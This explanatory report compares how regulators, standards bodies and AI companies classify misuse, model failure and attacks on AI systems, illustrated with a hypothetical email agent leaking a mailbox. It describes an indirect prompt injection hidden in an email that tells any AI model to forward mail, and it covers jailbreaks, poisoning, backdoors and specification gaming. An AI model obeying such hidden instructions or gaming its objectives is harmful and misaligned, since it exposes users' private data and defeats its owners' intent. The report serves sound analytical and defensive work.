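# How regulators, standards bodies and AI companies classify misuse, model failure and attacks on AI systems

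## Three ways AI does harm, and the words used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm in three ways. A person may deliberately use a system to hurt somebody, the system may fail without anyone intending it, or an outsider may interfere with the system and turn it against the people who rely on it. Regulators, standards bodies and AI companies deal with all three, but they classify them differently and sometimes use the same word for different events. These classifications affect what a company tests for and whom a regulator holds to account.

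### One leaked mailbox

In a hypothetical case, Anna works for a small firm that has bought an AI agent for its email. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, and this one can read, search, send and forward mail in every mailbox at the firm. One evening it forwards three years of Anna's correspondence, including salary slips and letters from her doctor, to an address outside the firm.

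Suppose first that a colleague who runs the firm's email is stalking Anna. His job lets him instruct the agent to act on any mailbox, so he doesn't need to trick it. He tells it to send Anna's mail to his private address, and it does. This is misuse, which means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm.

Suppose instead that Anna herself asked the agent to send the auditor "everything from March", meaning the March invoices, and the agent sent the whole mailbox. This is a model failure, which is harm that no user asked for and no attacker caused.

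Or suppose Anna received an email that looked like a parcel notice. It contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant reading it to forward the mailbox to a certain address. When Anna asked for a summary of her new mail, the agent read the hidden instruction and followed it. This is a system attack, in which someone interferes with an AI system, its data or its inputs against the interests of its owner or user.

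The same mail left the firm in each case, but different people could have prevented it. The firm could have made sure that no single administrator had unmonitored control over everyone's mailbox. The developer might have prevented the misreading with better training or testing. In the parcel notice case, whoever built the agent could have barred it from forwarding mail in bulk after reading a stranger's text. Anna could have worded her request about the invoices more carefully, but she could have done very little about the stalker or the parcel notice.

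Model failure covers mistakes and misalignment. A mistake comes from error or lack of ability, as in the incident with the auditor. Misalignment is a failure in which the model pursues an aim its developer and user did not intend. The same incident would be misalignment if training had rewarded the agent for closing requests quickly, and it sent the whole mailbox because this closed Anna's request at once, despite every indication that she would object. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), classifies a harmful failure as misalignment if the system knows that it will cause harm, and as a mistake if it does not. Shah and colleagues admit in a footnote that this relies on "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something", one that includes biases the model has absorbed in training. A log of the agent's actions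 would show the same forwarding command in both cases.

### The parts of a system and the ways into it

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its software, tools, data and permissions. This difference is central to Anna's case because a language model cannot forward mail itself. It produces a text request to forward the mail, and the surrounding software carries out the request unless its builders have added a rule against it.

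A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its provider has trained or instructed it to refuse. The stalker would have jailbroken the agent if it had refused his order and he had then persuaded it by inventing an internal investigation. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines the term slightly more narrowly, as prompts designed to "bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content". That wording fits chatbots better than agents, because forwarding a mailbox is an action rather than content.

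In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The parcel notice is an example, and it is indirect because the attacker never types anything to the agent. Data poisoning happens much earlier, when someone tampers with training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might plant web pages that teach a future model to forward mail whenever a certain phrase appears.

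Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) and availability (the service stays up). Anna's case was a loss of confidentiality. If the agent had rewritten her messages, that would have been a loss of integrity, and if it had locked her out, a loss of availability.

### Safety and security

Safety usually concerns accidents, and security concerns adversaries. Rescorla (2026) calls this division "conventional (but not universal)" in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*.

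Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) defend the division between safety and security in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with an analogy from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the number again from what he receives, and if the two differ, he knows that noise has damaged the text. But an attacker who changes the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key only they hold. The damage to the message may be the same in both cases, but the defence against noise fails against an opponent who adapts to it.

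The analogy fits Anna's agent fairly well. A developer who tests the agent on ten thousand ordinary requests gets a decent estimate of how often it will misread one. The same test gives much less assurance that the agent will resist hidden instructions, because an attacker looks for wording the developer did not try.

The stalker is harder to classify. He is clearly an adversary, but more Anna's than the system's. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience "against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", and he attacks none of these; he gives the agent an order it was built to obey. They concede that misuse complicates the boundary between safety and security. Other writers use "safety" broadly enough to include deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* opens its chapter on risks with malicious use. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World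 Agentic Systems*, a paper from the companies NVIDIA and Lakera, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) use "safety" to cover all unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and "security" for protection against attackers. A few pages later they say they will use the two terms interchangeably. A reader who sees "AI safety" on the cover of an official document therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the document covers attackers.

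### Three meanings of "misuse"

"Misuse" causes more trouble still, since its meanings come from separate professions and hardly overlap.

In national-security and AI-safety writing, "misuse" means malicious use by a person. The clearest primary text is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency for developers of large general-purpose models. Its glossary defines misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm", and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. Of Anna's three misfortunes, only the stalker clearly qualifies. The guidelines cover system attacks indirectly, by recommending that developers protect a model against unauthorised access, because a thief who copies it can then misuse it. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the user acts "against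 the intent of the developer". Taken literally, this excludes a company that builds an agent for stalkers and sells it to them.

Product-safety law uses "misuse" for ordinary behaviour that a manufacturer should expect, such as standing on a chair or opening a paint tin with a screwdriver. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, has long called this "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Union adopted the term in its AI Act of 2024, which Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes as "a product safety legislation at heart". In the European Commission's published text, *Article 3* defines the term as any use that departs from the system's intended purpose, where this "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies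 in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

If the seller had described the agent as a tool for sorting newsletters and Anna's firm had let it handle the payroll, that would be misuse in the Act's sense, even though nobody meant any harm. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act requires providers to anticipate such misuse, a requirement that matters most for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The definition applies with or without malice, so the stalker might fall under it too if the provider could have foreseen conduct like his. Anna's request about the invoices does not, because she used the agent for its intended purpose.

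Security specialists have added a meaning of "misuse" in which the agent does the misusing. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Tool Misuse" in its *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents. The term covers cases where "attackers manipulate AI agents to abuse their integrated tools" through deceptive prompts or commands, while the agent stays within its authorised permissions. The parcel notice clearly fits this definition, but the stalker's order fits it doubtfully, if at all, because the order wasn't deceptive.

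Even within OWASP, the meaning of "misuse" has changed. In December 2025, it published a top-ten list of risks for agents with an entry on "tool misuse and exploitation". The post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs" and gives Amazon's assistant Amazon Q as an example. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the entry as misuse through "unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs". Instructions can be ambiguous without an attacker, so Anna's "everything from March" now counts as well. Ghosh and colleagues describe misuse just as broadly, as "adversarial or unsafe invocation of legitimate tool functionality".

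NIST's definition of misuse covers the stalker but not the misread request, while tool misuse covers the misread request and the parcel notice but has no obvious place for the stalker. Two people could agree that their organisations "address misuse" and have no case in common. This could plausibly happen, because according to OWASP (2025), the board that reviewed the top-ten list included representatives of NIST and the European Commission, whose own texts use the word in the other two senses.

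Lin and colleagues use the word "misuse" more broadly than any of these, so that it covers nearly everything that can go wrong. They count it as misuse "in a safety context" when a user relies on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data.

### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. People want one for AI harms for at least three reasons: to assign responsibility, to choose safeguards (measures that make a harm less likely or less severe), and to count incidents. A lawyer, an engineer and a statistician would sort Anna's cases differently without any of them being wrong.

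The lawyer asks who had a duty and the means to fulfil it. The AI Act defines some of the roles. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Anna's firm is a deployer. If it gave the stalker his sweeping rights, it shares the blame, whereas the misread request points to the provider. The parcel notice points to both, because one sold an agent that follows strangers' instructions and the other connected it to a mailbox that strangers can write to. If Anna had run the same agent at home on her private mail, the Act would not count her as a deployer, so one fewer party might be responsible for the same leak.

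The engineer cares about what would have stopped the leak. If the agent had needed its user's confirmation before forwarding more than ten messages, Anna would probably have pressed "no" after the misreading and again after the parcel notice, but the stalker would have pressed "yes". For this safeguard, the engineer would therefore group the accident with the attack and treat misuse separately. Shah and colleagues likewise group harms into risk areas by the countermeasures that work against them. They warn that the result is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of itself, and they would then apply the measures against both misuse and misalignment. The engineer has another reason to distinguish those two. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?*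 that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. On a smaller scale, an agent in Anna's office that follows its user's wishes more faithfully also serves the stalker better.

Overlapping areas are no use to statisticians, who need a known rule for how often each incident counts and must work from whatever the incident records contain. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses records up to August 31, 2026 from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It sorts them by harm to rights, physical safety or economic assets, and calculates shares of all harm labels, so an incident with two labels counts twice as much as an incident with one. Anna's leak would presumably get the same label whichever story was true. This makes counting easier, because nobody has to find out why the agent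 forwarded the mail, but the agent's provider cannot use the resulting figures to decide whether to spend its money on screening administrators, better training or filtering incoming messages.

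## Classifying by cause: who or what set the harm in motion

People who classify AI harms by cause sort each harm by who or what set it in motion, because they expect the answer to show who must act to prevent the next one. Fire investigators look for causes for a similar reason. A burned house may look the same whether the cause was arson or bad wiring, but the police deal with arson, while an electrician and the building inspector deal with bad wiring.

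The three stories about Anna's mailbox form a small classification by cause. Government departments, researchers and companies have built larger ones. They mostly agree on how to classify the stalker and the misread request, but they disagree about the parcel notice and about harms that nobody in particular caused.

### Homeland Security's three types

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors. It based them on risk assessments that the agencies responsible for those sectors had completed in January. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the analysis sorts the risks into three types: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

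In an attack using AI, the infrastructure is the target and AI is the tool. SecurityWeek gives the definition as the use of AI "to enhance, plan, or scale" physical attacks or cyber compromises. Having a chatbot write convincing emails to a power company's engineers would count if a gang did it as part of an attack, even if the company owns no AI.

An attack targeting an AI system is an attack on AI that critical infrastructure depends on. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Security snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, gives examples including tampering with algorithms or data, interrupting a service, and evasion, which means feeding a model inputs designed to make it misread them.

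Failures in design and implementation need no attacker. Hogan Lovells lists statistical bias, patchy maintenance, and staff who rely on AI too much or too little. It also lists supply chain vulnerabilities, which are harder to classify because a weakness in bought-in software often does no harm until somebody exploits it, and the incident is then both a failure and an attack. The US Department of Energy's four categories from the same spring, as reported in Dark Reading's *Feds*, are unintended failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and a compromised supply chain. The last category covers bought-in software, although a supply chain is a way into a system rather than a cause like the other three.

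If the cause shows who must act, each type should need its own safeguards. The DHS guidelines partly support this. The sector agencies had proposed measures that suit particular causes, such as validating datasets and models, human oversight of automated processes, and rules for how staff may use AI. Validation helps against badly trained models and tampered data, but not against a gang with its own chatbot. Older measures that the agencies also proposed, such as staff training and incident response plans, are more relevant to that threat.

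DHS recommends the same main strategy for all three types, however, and took its four parts from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Operators should build an organisation that takes AI risk seriously (govern), work out where and how they use AI (map), find repeatable ways to measure the risks (measure), and act on the most important ones (manage). According to Industrial Cyber, "some mitigations may address multiple risks, while others will be narrowly focused".

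The type also doesn't determine who is responsible for mitigation. Duo quotes DHS telling operators to find out where they depend on AI vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly". For example, if a hospital's AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a patient's email, the hospital can immediately classify this as an attack on an AI system, but it must still read its contract to find out whether it or the vendor was responsible for filtering the mail.

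By the end of 2024 DHS had published a second document, organized by actor. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes it as a resource for each layer of the AI supply chain: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, and the civil society and public bodies that protect consumers. This is a more direct way to tell people what to do, but a developer who reads only the developers' part may not see how an operator's decision creates a danger that the developer could have removed.

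The status of the April guidelines has been uncertain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order under which DHS wrote them. They were always advisory, so the revocation removed their mandate but did not forbid anyone to follow them.

### Six mechanisms from real incidents

DHS worked from what sector agencies expected to go wrong, whereas *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on past incidents. Hoffmann wrote the report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses.

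CSET had earlier developed a method for analysing such reports, centred on the "chain of harm", the events that lead from an AI system's deployment to someone being harmed. An incident counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. CSET's researchers applied the method to more than 200 incidents and recorded the type of incident and the harm in each case. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in the chains. Because the original incidents had not been chosen at random, she then tested the mechanisms on a random sample.

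Three of the six involve someone who means harm. In harm by design, the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose. Hoffmann's examples range from apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people to military targeting systems, which may be lawful to use. In AI misuse, only the user means harm, as when members of the online forum 4chan used a voice model from ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. Attacks on AI systems are cyberattacks that change what a system does or extract its secrets. When Hoffmann wrote, most attacks in the database were experiments by security researchers. One such experiment showed that attackers could make Tesla's driver assistance steer a car into oncoming traffic.

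The other three mechanisms do not require malicious intent. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction, a decline in performance or a biased result. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to examine the software.

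A failure of human oversight occurs when the person who should catch a machine's error fails to do so. ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate so high that it should have been obvious the software was useless. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas based on the results.

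Integration harm is the least familiar of the six. It occurs when a system works and nobody attacks or misuses it, but using it in a particular setting causes harm. For example, Starbucks introduced an algorithm that matched shifts to the expected number of customers. It saved the company money but left employees with working hours that changed from week to week, often at short notice. Hoffmann thinks Starbucks probably did not intend to cause hardship; it had not taken its workers' needs into account.

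### Why the developer's intent matters

Hoffmann's distinction between misuse and harm by design is the best argument for classifying by cause. The distinction makes little difference to a victim. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online is hurt in the same way whether someone made it with an app built for that purpose or with a general image generator whose developer had tried to prevent such images.

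But the remedies have almost nothing in common. A developer can help prevent misuse by restricting what the model produces, giving access to its most capable models only gradually, and hiring people to look for harmful uses before criminals find them. These measures don't help if the developer wants the harm. In that case, governments can ban the system outright. Where society accepts the harm, as it may with weapons and policing, Hoffmann recommends clear conditions for relying on the system, named people who answer for its use, and an independent body with the power to investigate.

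The same reasoning covers a company that sells an email agent to stalkers, a case that Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse leaves out. Hoffmann's scheme would classify the product as harm by design, and an inspector who knows this won't spend time asking the company to add refusals.

Her other mechanisms also lead to distinct remedies, though with less certainty. Against attacks, she advises developers and deployers to assume that attackers will compromise parts of a system, and to avoid basing any important decision on a single input. She expects some AI failures whatever the standards, so people need a way to contest a decision and have a human review it. For integration harm, she proposes assessing the likely effects before deployment, including by consulting the people affected. Human oversight is the hardest to fix, because explanations of an AI system's output can make its supervisors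 trust it too much, while people who know a lot about AI tend to trust it too little and make worse decisions as a result.

The mechanism of a failure identifies the responsible party less reliably than this list suggests. Hoffmann counts many crashes of partly automated cars as failures of human oversight, because the driver should have been watching the road. Yet the US road safety regulator found many cases in which the car handed control back less than one second before impact, too late for the driver to do much. The regulator also held that manufacturers' design choices were at least partly to blame for drivers' inattention. Someone who relied on the label alone would try to retrain the driver, even though the manufacturer could change the car.

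Hoffmann's distinction between misuse and attack is also unclear. Antisemitic groups once labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller" so that Google's image search would show them to anyone who typed those words. Hoffmann calls this misuse of the search algorithm. But the groups planted material for the algorithm to find, without needing to ask Google for anything, much as the sender of the parcel notice planted text for Anna's agent to read. They also acted against the interests of Google and its users. By that standard they attacked the system, even though they did not break into it.

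### The mailbox in five classifications

Hoffmann's method can find only mechanisms that have already produced incidents. None of her six mechanisms is specifically for a model that knowingly pursues its own aim. Such a case would presumably count as an AI failure, the same category as a biased risk score or an error about diabetes.

Shah and colleagues wrote about future systems far more capable than those in the database, so they made misalignment one of their four risk areas, alongside misuse, mistakes and structural risks. They distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, and the developer can try to block that person's access to dangerous capabilities. When the model itself is the adversary, the risk is misalignment, and the developer has to change how it trains the model or restrict what the model can do. A mistake has no adversary. Structural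 risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarises as malicious use ("where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm"), malfunctions (systems failing or operating outside intended parameters) and systemic risks (broader harms to society from widespread use). Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control, so a chatbot's wrong answer and a model that escapes human supervision come under the same heading. Shah and colleagues would normally put them in different areas. Grouping them does little harm in an overview, but the difference matters to developers because a model that makes errors will usually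 make them during testing too, while a model that acts deliberately may behave well until the test is over.

The Chinese classification sorts risks by where they lie in the technology or its use, with less emphasis on intent. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in 2024 by TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, traced risks to "inherent technical flaws as well as misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI" and divided them into inherent risks and application risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version, of September 2025, added derivative risks to cover the wider effects of large-scale adoption, such as lost jobs and the demand for energy.

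A third version followed on September 14, 2026. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes an updated classification of risks that keeps the logic of classifying them, addressing them with technology and governing them as a whole. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories, each with its own section of technical countermeasures, and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Agents cut across the three categories because an agent is a kind of system, not a cause, so Anna's agent would fall under the appendix whichever story was true.

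TC260 ties risks to remedies more closely than DHS did. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, say the core of version 2.0 is its pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures. Version 2.0 is not binding but may well shape Chinese standards. TC260 says developers should leave sensitive material out of a model's training data to keep terrorists from learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from the model. It also says people should have a circuit breaker or a one-click way to take over if they are losing control of a system in an extreme situation.

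In the first of these pairs, the terrorist sets the harm in motion, but the developer has to act. This is normal for misuse, since the people who cause it are the least likely to follow safety guidelines. In some pairs, though, the countermeasure doesn't fit the risk. TC260 warned that freely downloadable models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and its countermeasure was to better assess how security flaws spread from such models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, with good reason, since a criminal who retrains a model for fraud does not need it to have a flaw.

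The table applies the definitions in the five classifications to Anna's three cases.

| Classification | The stalker's order | The misread request | The parcel notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS guidelines | Attack using AI, if it counts as an attack on infrastructure | Failure in design and implementation | Attack targeting an AI system |
| Hoffmann | AI misuse | AI failure | Attack on an AI system |
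| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction | Unclear: malicious use by an outsider, or malfunction |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake, or misalignment if the agent knew it would do harm | No obvious place; perhaps a mistake |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Application risk | Inherent risk | Inherent risk as an adversarial attack, or application risk as an exploited vulnerability |

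The schemes mostly agree in the first two columns. DHS fits the stalker case poorly only because it was written for infrastructure such as power stations, not for one employee's private letters. Most of the disagreement is in the last column, where only DHS and Hoffmann have a category that plainly fits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight subheadings on risks, none of them devoted to attacks on AI systems; the one on cyberattacks comes under malicious use. The leak fits malicious use in that the sender of the parcel notice used AI to cause harm, though the AI was Anna's. It is also a malfunction, because the agent operated outside its intended parameters. Shah and colleagues count harm as misuse only if a user orders it, and Anna ordered only a summary of her mail. They define a mistake as harm an AI does without knowing it, so the leak counts as a mistake even though a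 thief caused it deliberately.

China's second framework divides attacks among three headings, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). It groups adversarial attacks with technical issues such as bias and robustness, poisoning with data, and malicious exploitation with application security. This may help an engineer, because it shows which part of the system to repair, but anyone who wants to know how often outsiders attack AI systems has to collect cases from all three headings. Privacy leakage, also listed under data, is a harm rather than a cause, and all three of Anna's stories end in a leak of private mail.

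Systemic, structural and derivative risks are difficult to classify by cause. When many firms replace staff with AI and unemployment rises, there may be no single firm that could have changed the outcome by holding back. Calling the harm systemic is accurate, but a government learns from the label only that no single party is responsible. Hoffmann largely avoids this difficulty by leaving out harms that do not occur as separate incidents, such as AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Integration harm includes some of these risks, but she can still name a party to act in those cases because a particular company decided to deploy a particular system.

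### When causes combine

Causes can also combine, and a person can be more or less to blame for each one. Suppose the firm has taken the agent away from the stalker, so he writes the parcel notice himself and sends it to Anna. The agent, which its developer has trained poorly, treats the hidden text as an instruction. It asks her whether to forward 4,000 messages, and she clicks "yes", as she has on thirty such requests already that day. The stalker has attacked the system to misuse it, the model has failed, and so has the human check. Singling out one of these as the cause of the leak would be arbitrary.

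Hoffmann concedes most of this. She writes that mechanisms are "often not as clear-cut as they appear" in her report and that several can operate at once. People often attack systems in order to misuse them, poor performance and poor oversight occur together, and a system designed to do harm can malfunction and do more harm than its makers wanted. She therefore lets one incident count under several mechanisms, which handles combined causes well. Anna's leak would get four labels, each pointing to a safeguard that might have stopped it.

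Intent is harder to deal with. Hoffmann divides her mechanisms into intentional and unintentional, but says that intentionality is a spectrum. Many developers fall between those who want to hurt people and those who could not have foreseen the damage. They never thought about it, or they saw it coming and went ahead. Suppose the seller of Anna's agent knew from its own tests that the agent often forwarded too much, and released it anyway because a competitor was about to launch. The seller accepted that some people's letters would leak, though it did not want that to happen.

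Such cases make it particularly hard to distinguish harm by design from integration harm, because outsiders seldom know what a company considered before it released a product. Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. She also has difficulty distinguishing misuse from harm by design, because someone who sees only a fake picture often cannot tell whether its maker used an ordinary image generator or a tool built for the purpose.

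She replies that the separation still helps in choosing safeguards, even when the categories overlap, because different people have to be stopped. If the developer intends the harm, measures against users will not prevent it, and if only the user does, there is no reason to ban the product.

The reply is convincing for anyone who plans ahead. A legislator who wants fewer fake nude pictures can ban apps made to produce them and require ordinary image generators to refuse such requests. She can do this without knowing which source produced a given picture, as long as she knows that both exist.

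Hoffmann's rule is less convincing when the label determines the response to the harm. Under this rule, a reckless developer whose product works as designed gets the benefit of the doubt, and the harm counts as integration harm. The recommended safeguard is then an assessment of the product's effects before deployment, which a reckless developer is especially likely to treat as a formality. Hoffmann suggests that later work could distinguish more degrees of intent. This would help with the seller of Anna's agent, provided that someone could see its test results.

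Her report also concedes that unintentional harm is harder to address. When there is an attacker or a malicious user, she writes, measures can target that person, but the cause of unintentional harm is harder to pinpoint, and preventing it usually involves more parties. She also finds that most incidents are unintentional. The cause therefore shows who must act most clearly for the less common kinds of harm.

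The *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* report proposes another way to find that party. It would divide responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. In the combined story, the developer could have trained the agent to ignore instructions in incoming mail, and the firm could have capped how many messages the agent could forward. Both could have done this without knowing whether the next leak would begin with a stalker, a stranger or a badly worded request. Knowing the possible causes would still have helped them choose measures, because a cap limits the damage in all three cases, while training against hidden instructions helps only against tricks like the stranger's.

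## Treating all three as security problems

The cap on forwarded messages helps whatever started the leak, and security specialists generalise from measures like it. They argue that whoever runs an AI system has to protect its secrets, make sure it behaves correctly and keep it running. A firm that has lost three years of an employee's letters has failed to do that, regardless of the cause. Protection has to be in place before a leak happens, and investigators can look for the cause later.

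The view also suits how organisations work. Large firms usually have a security department with a budget, an incident plan and the authority to shut systems down, and few have a department for misaligned models. But official texts differ on how much misuse and model failure the security department should take on. NIST drew the boundary in four different places between March 2025 and November 2026, once jointly with two other agencies.

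### An attack in five dimensions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) limits its scope to problems that involve an attacker. NIST published the taxonomy in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data and classifies them along five dimensions, which the parcel notice can illustrate.

One dimension is the type of system. Predictive AI assigns labels or estimates numbers, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text or images. Anna's agent runs on a generative model. Another dimension is the stage at which the attack happens. The parcel notice reached a finished model in daily use, whereas data poisoning happens during training. A third is the attacker's goals, meaning the properties of the system that he wants to violate. The sender wanted Anna's letters, so his target was privacy.

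The taxonomy also covers what the attacker can do and what he knows. Someone attacking generative AI may control part of the training data, send queries to the model, change its parameters, or alter documents and web pages that the model will read later. The sender of the parcel notice could email Anna but could not type to her agent. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing. The parcel notice attack requires very little knowledge. An attacker wanting to prepare more thoroughly can practise on a freely downloadable model, because some attacks that work on such models also work on closed ones.

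This level of detail helps an engineer decide where to put a defence. The sender controlled only incoming mail, so a barrier between that mail and the forwarding tool would have stopped him, but cleaner training data would not have.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists three attacker goals for predictive AI, which closely follow confidentiality, integrity and availability. It uses "privacy" instead of confidentiality because researchers in the field use that word both for a model's own secrets and for the personal data it may reveal. Hidden instructions in an email can serve any of the three goals. They can tell the model to work through an endless task before it answers, which makes it unavailable to Anna, or to leave certain facts out of a summary, which damages integrity. In one of the taxonomy's examples of a privacy attack, which is almost exactly Anna's case, a model in an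 email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. In a worse variant, the email tells the model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

These attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is given to read through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it.

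### Misuse and misalignment as attacker goals

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add another attacker goal, "misuse enablement". The attacker tries to get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Vassilev and colleagues do not classify the harm that may follow. They argue that the techniques for defeating restrictions are much the same across models and kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can list the techniques without specifying what attackers want to use them for.

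Under this taxonomy, the stalker has carried out an attack if he has to jailbreak the agent, though other writers dispute that classification. If the agent obeys at once, he has circumvented nothing, so the taxonomy has no entry for what he did, even though Anna is no better off. This type of attack is therefore impossible against an agent that has no restrictions.

The index of attacks lists prompt injection under all four goals: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection under only the first three. Techniques are repeated because one technique can serve several goals. Prompt injection has the same identification number under every goal, so a statistician can count attacks by technique, which may be clear from an email, and leave the attacker's purpose open when it is unknown.

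"Misaligned outputs", listed under integrity, refers to attacks in which hidden text makes a system produce content that suits the attacker instead of what the user wants. These are system attacks, not model failures. The label is more misleading, since someone might expect it to cover models that pursue aims of their own.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude model failures. They consider flaws in design or implementation that cause trouble without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, to be outside their field, so their taxonomy does not cover the misread request. They also leave ordinary break-ins, such as those into the servers a model runs on, to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

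These limits are sensible for a work based on a literature review, conversations with experts and the writers' own research. The field had produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024, and they needed to be organized. The work describes what attackers can do, in many cases as researchers have demonstrated it, but not how often they do it.

A new edition is in draft. According to NIST (2026), the November 9 draft focuses on attacks on agents, has a separate index for them, and is open for comment until December 18. It keeps the title and the general scheme of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, but replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). Other US agency documents from the autumn of 2026 also use the new term and apply it to agents of the familiar kind, which consist of a generative model and software that gives it tools.

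### Security without an attacker

Ten months after the taxonomy, another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), took a wider view. Its own tests had shown that outsiders could hijack AI agents, and it asked the public how to secure them. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes three types of risk. Two involve someone who means harm: attacks on a model during training or use, and models in which somebody has hidden a backdoor, a trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. The other is that an "uncompromised" model, even without an attacker, behaves in a way that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

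CAISI's two examples of this are models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. The version of Anna's story in which training had rewarded the agent for speed is a case of specification gaming. A simple misreading seems to qualify too, because the definition depends on which property of the system is at risk, not on why it is at risk. Under this definition, a failure that exposes someone's secrets is a security matter even if there is no culprit.

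The wider definition makes more sense for agents than for chatbots. When a chatbot misunderstands a question, the user may notice the bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may have sent out the mailbox's contents before anyone can check. CAISI therefore limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and its questions included how operators might undo an agent's actions.

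In the request, CAISI does not seek comments on people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. It refers readers instead to NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidelines on misuse risk, whose definition covers only Anna's stalker. The guidelines were still in their second public draft when CAISI cited them in January 2026. The division is tidy for the agency, with one document for harm that people do with AI and another for harm done to or by an agent. It might seem less tidy to a security manager at Anna's firm, because the request covers only two of the three possible leaks and the misuse guidelines are for developers of large models, not a small firm whose email administrator has too much power.

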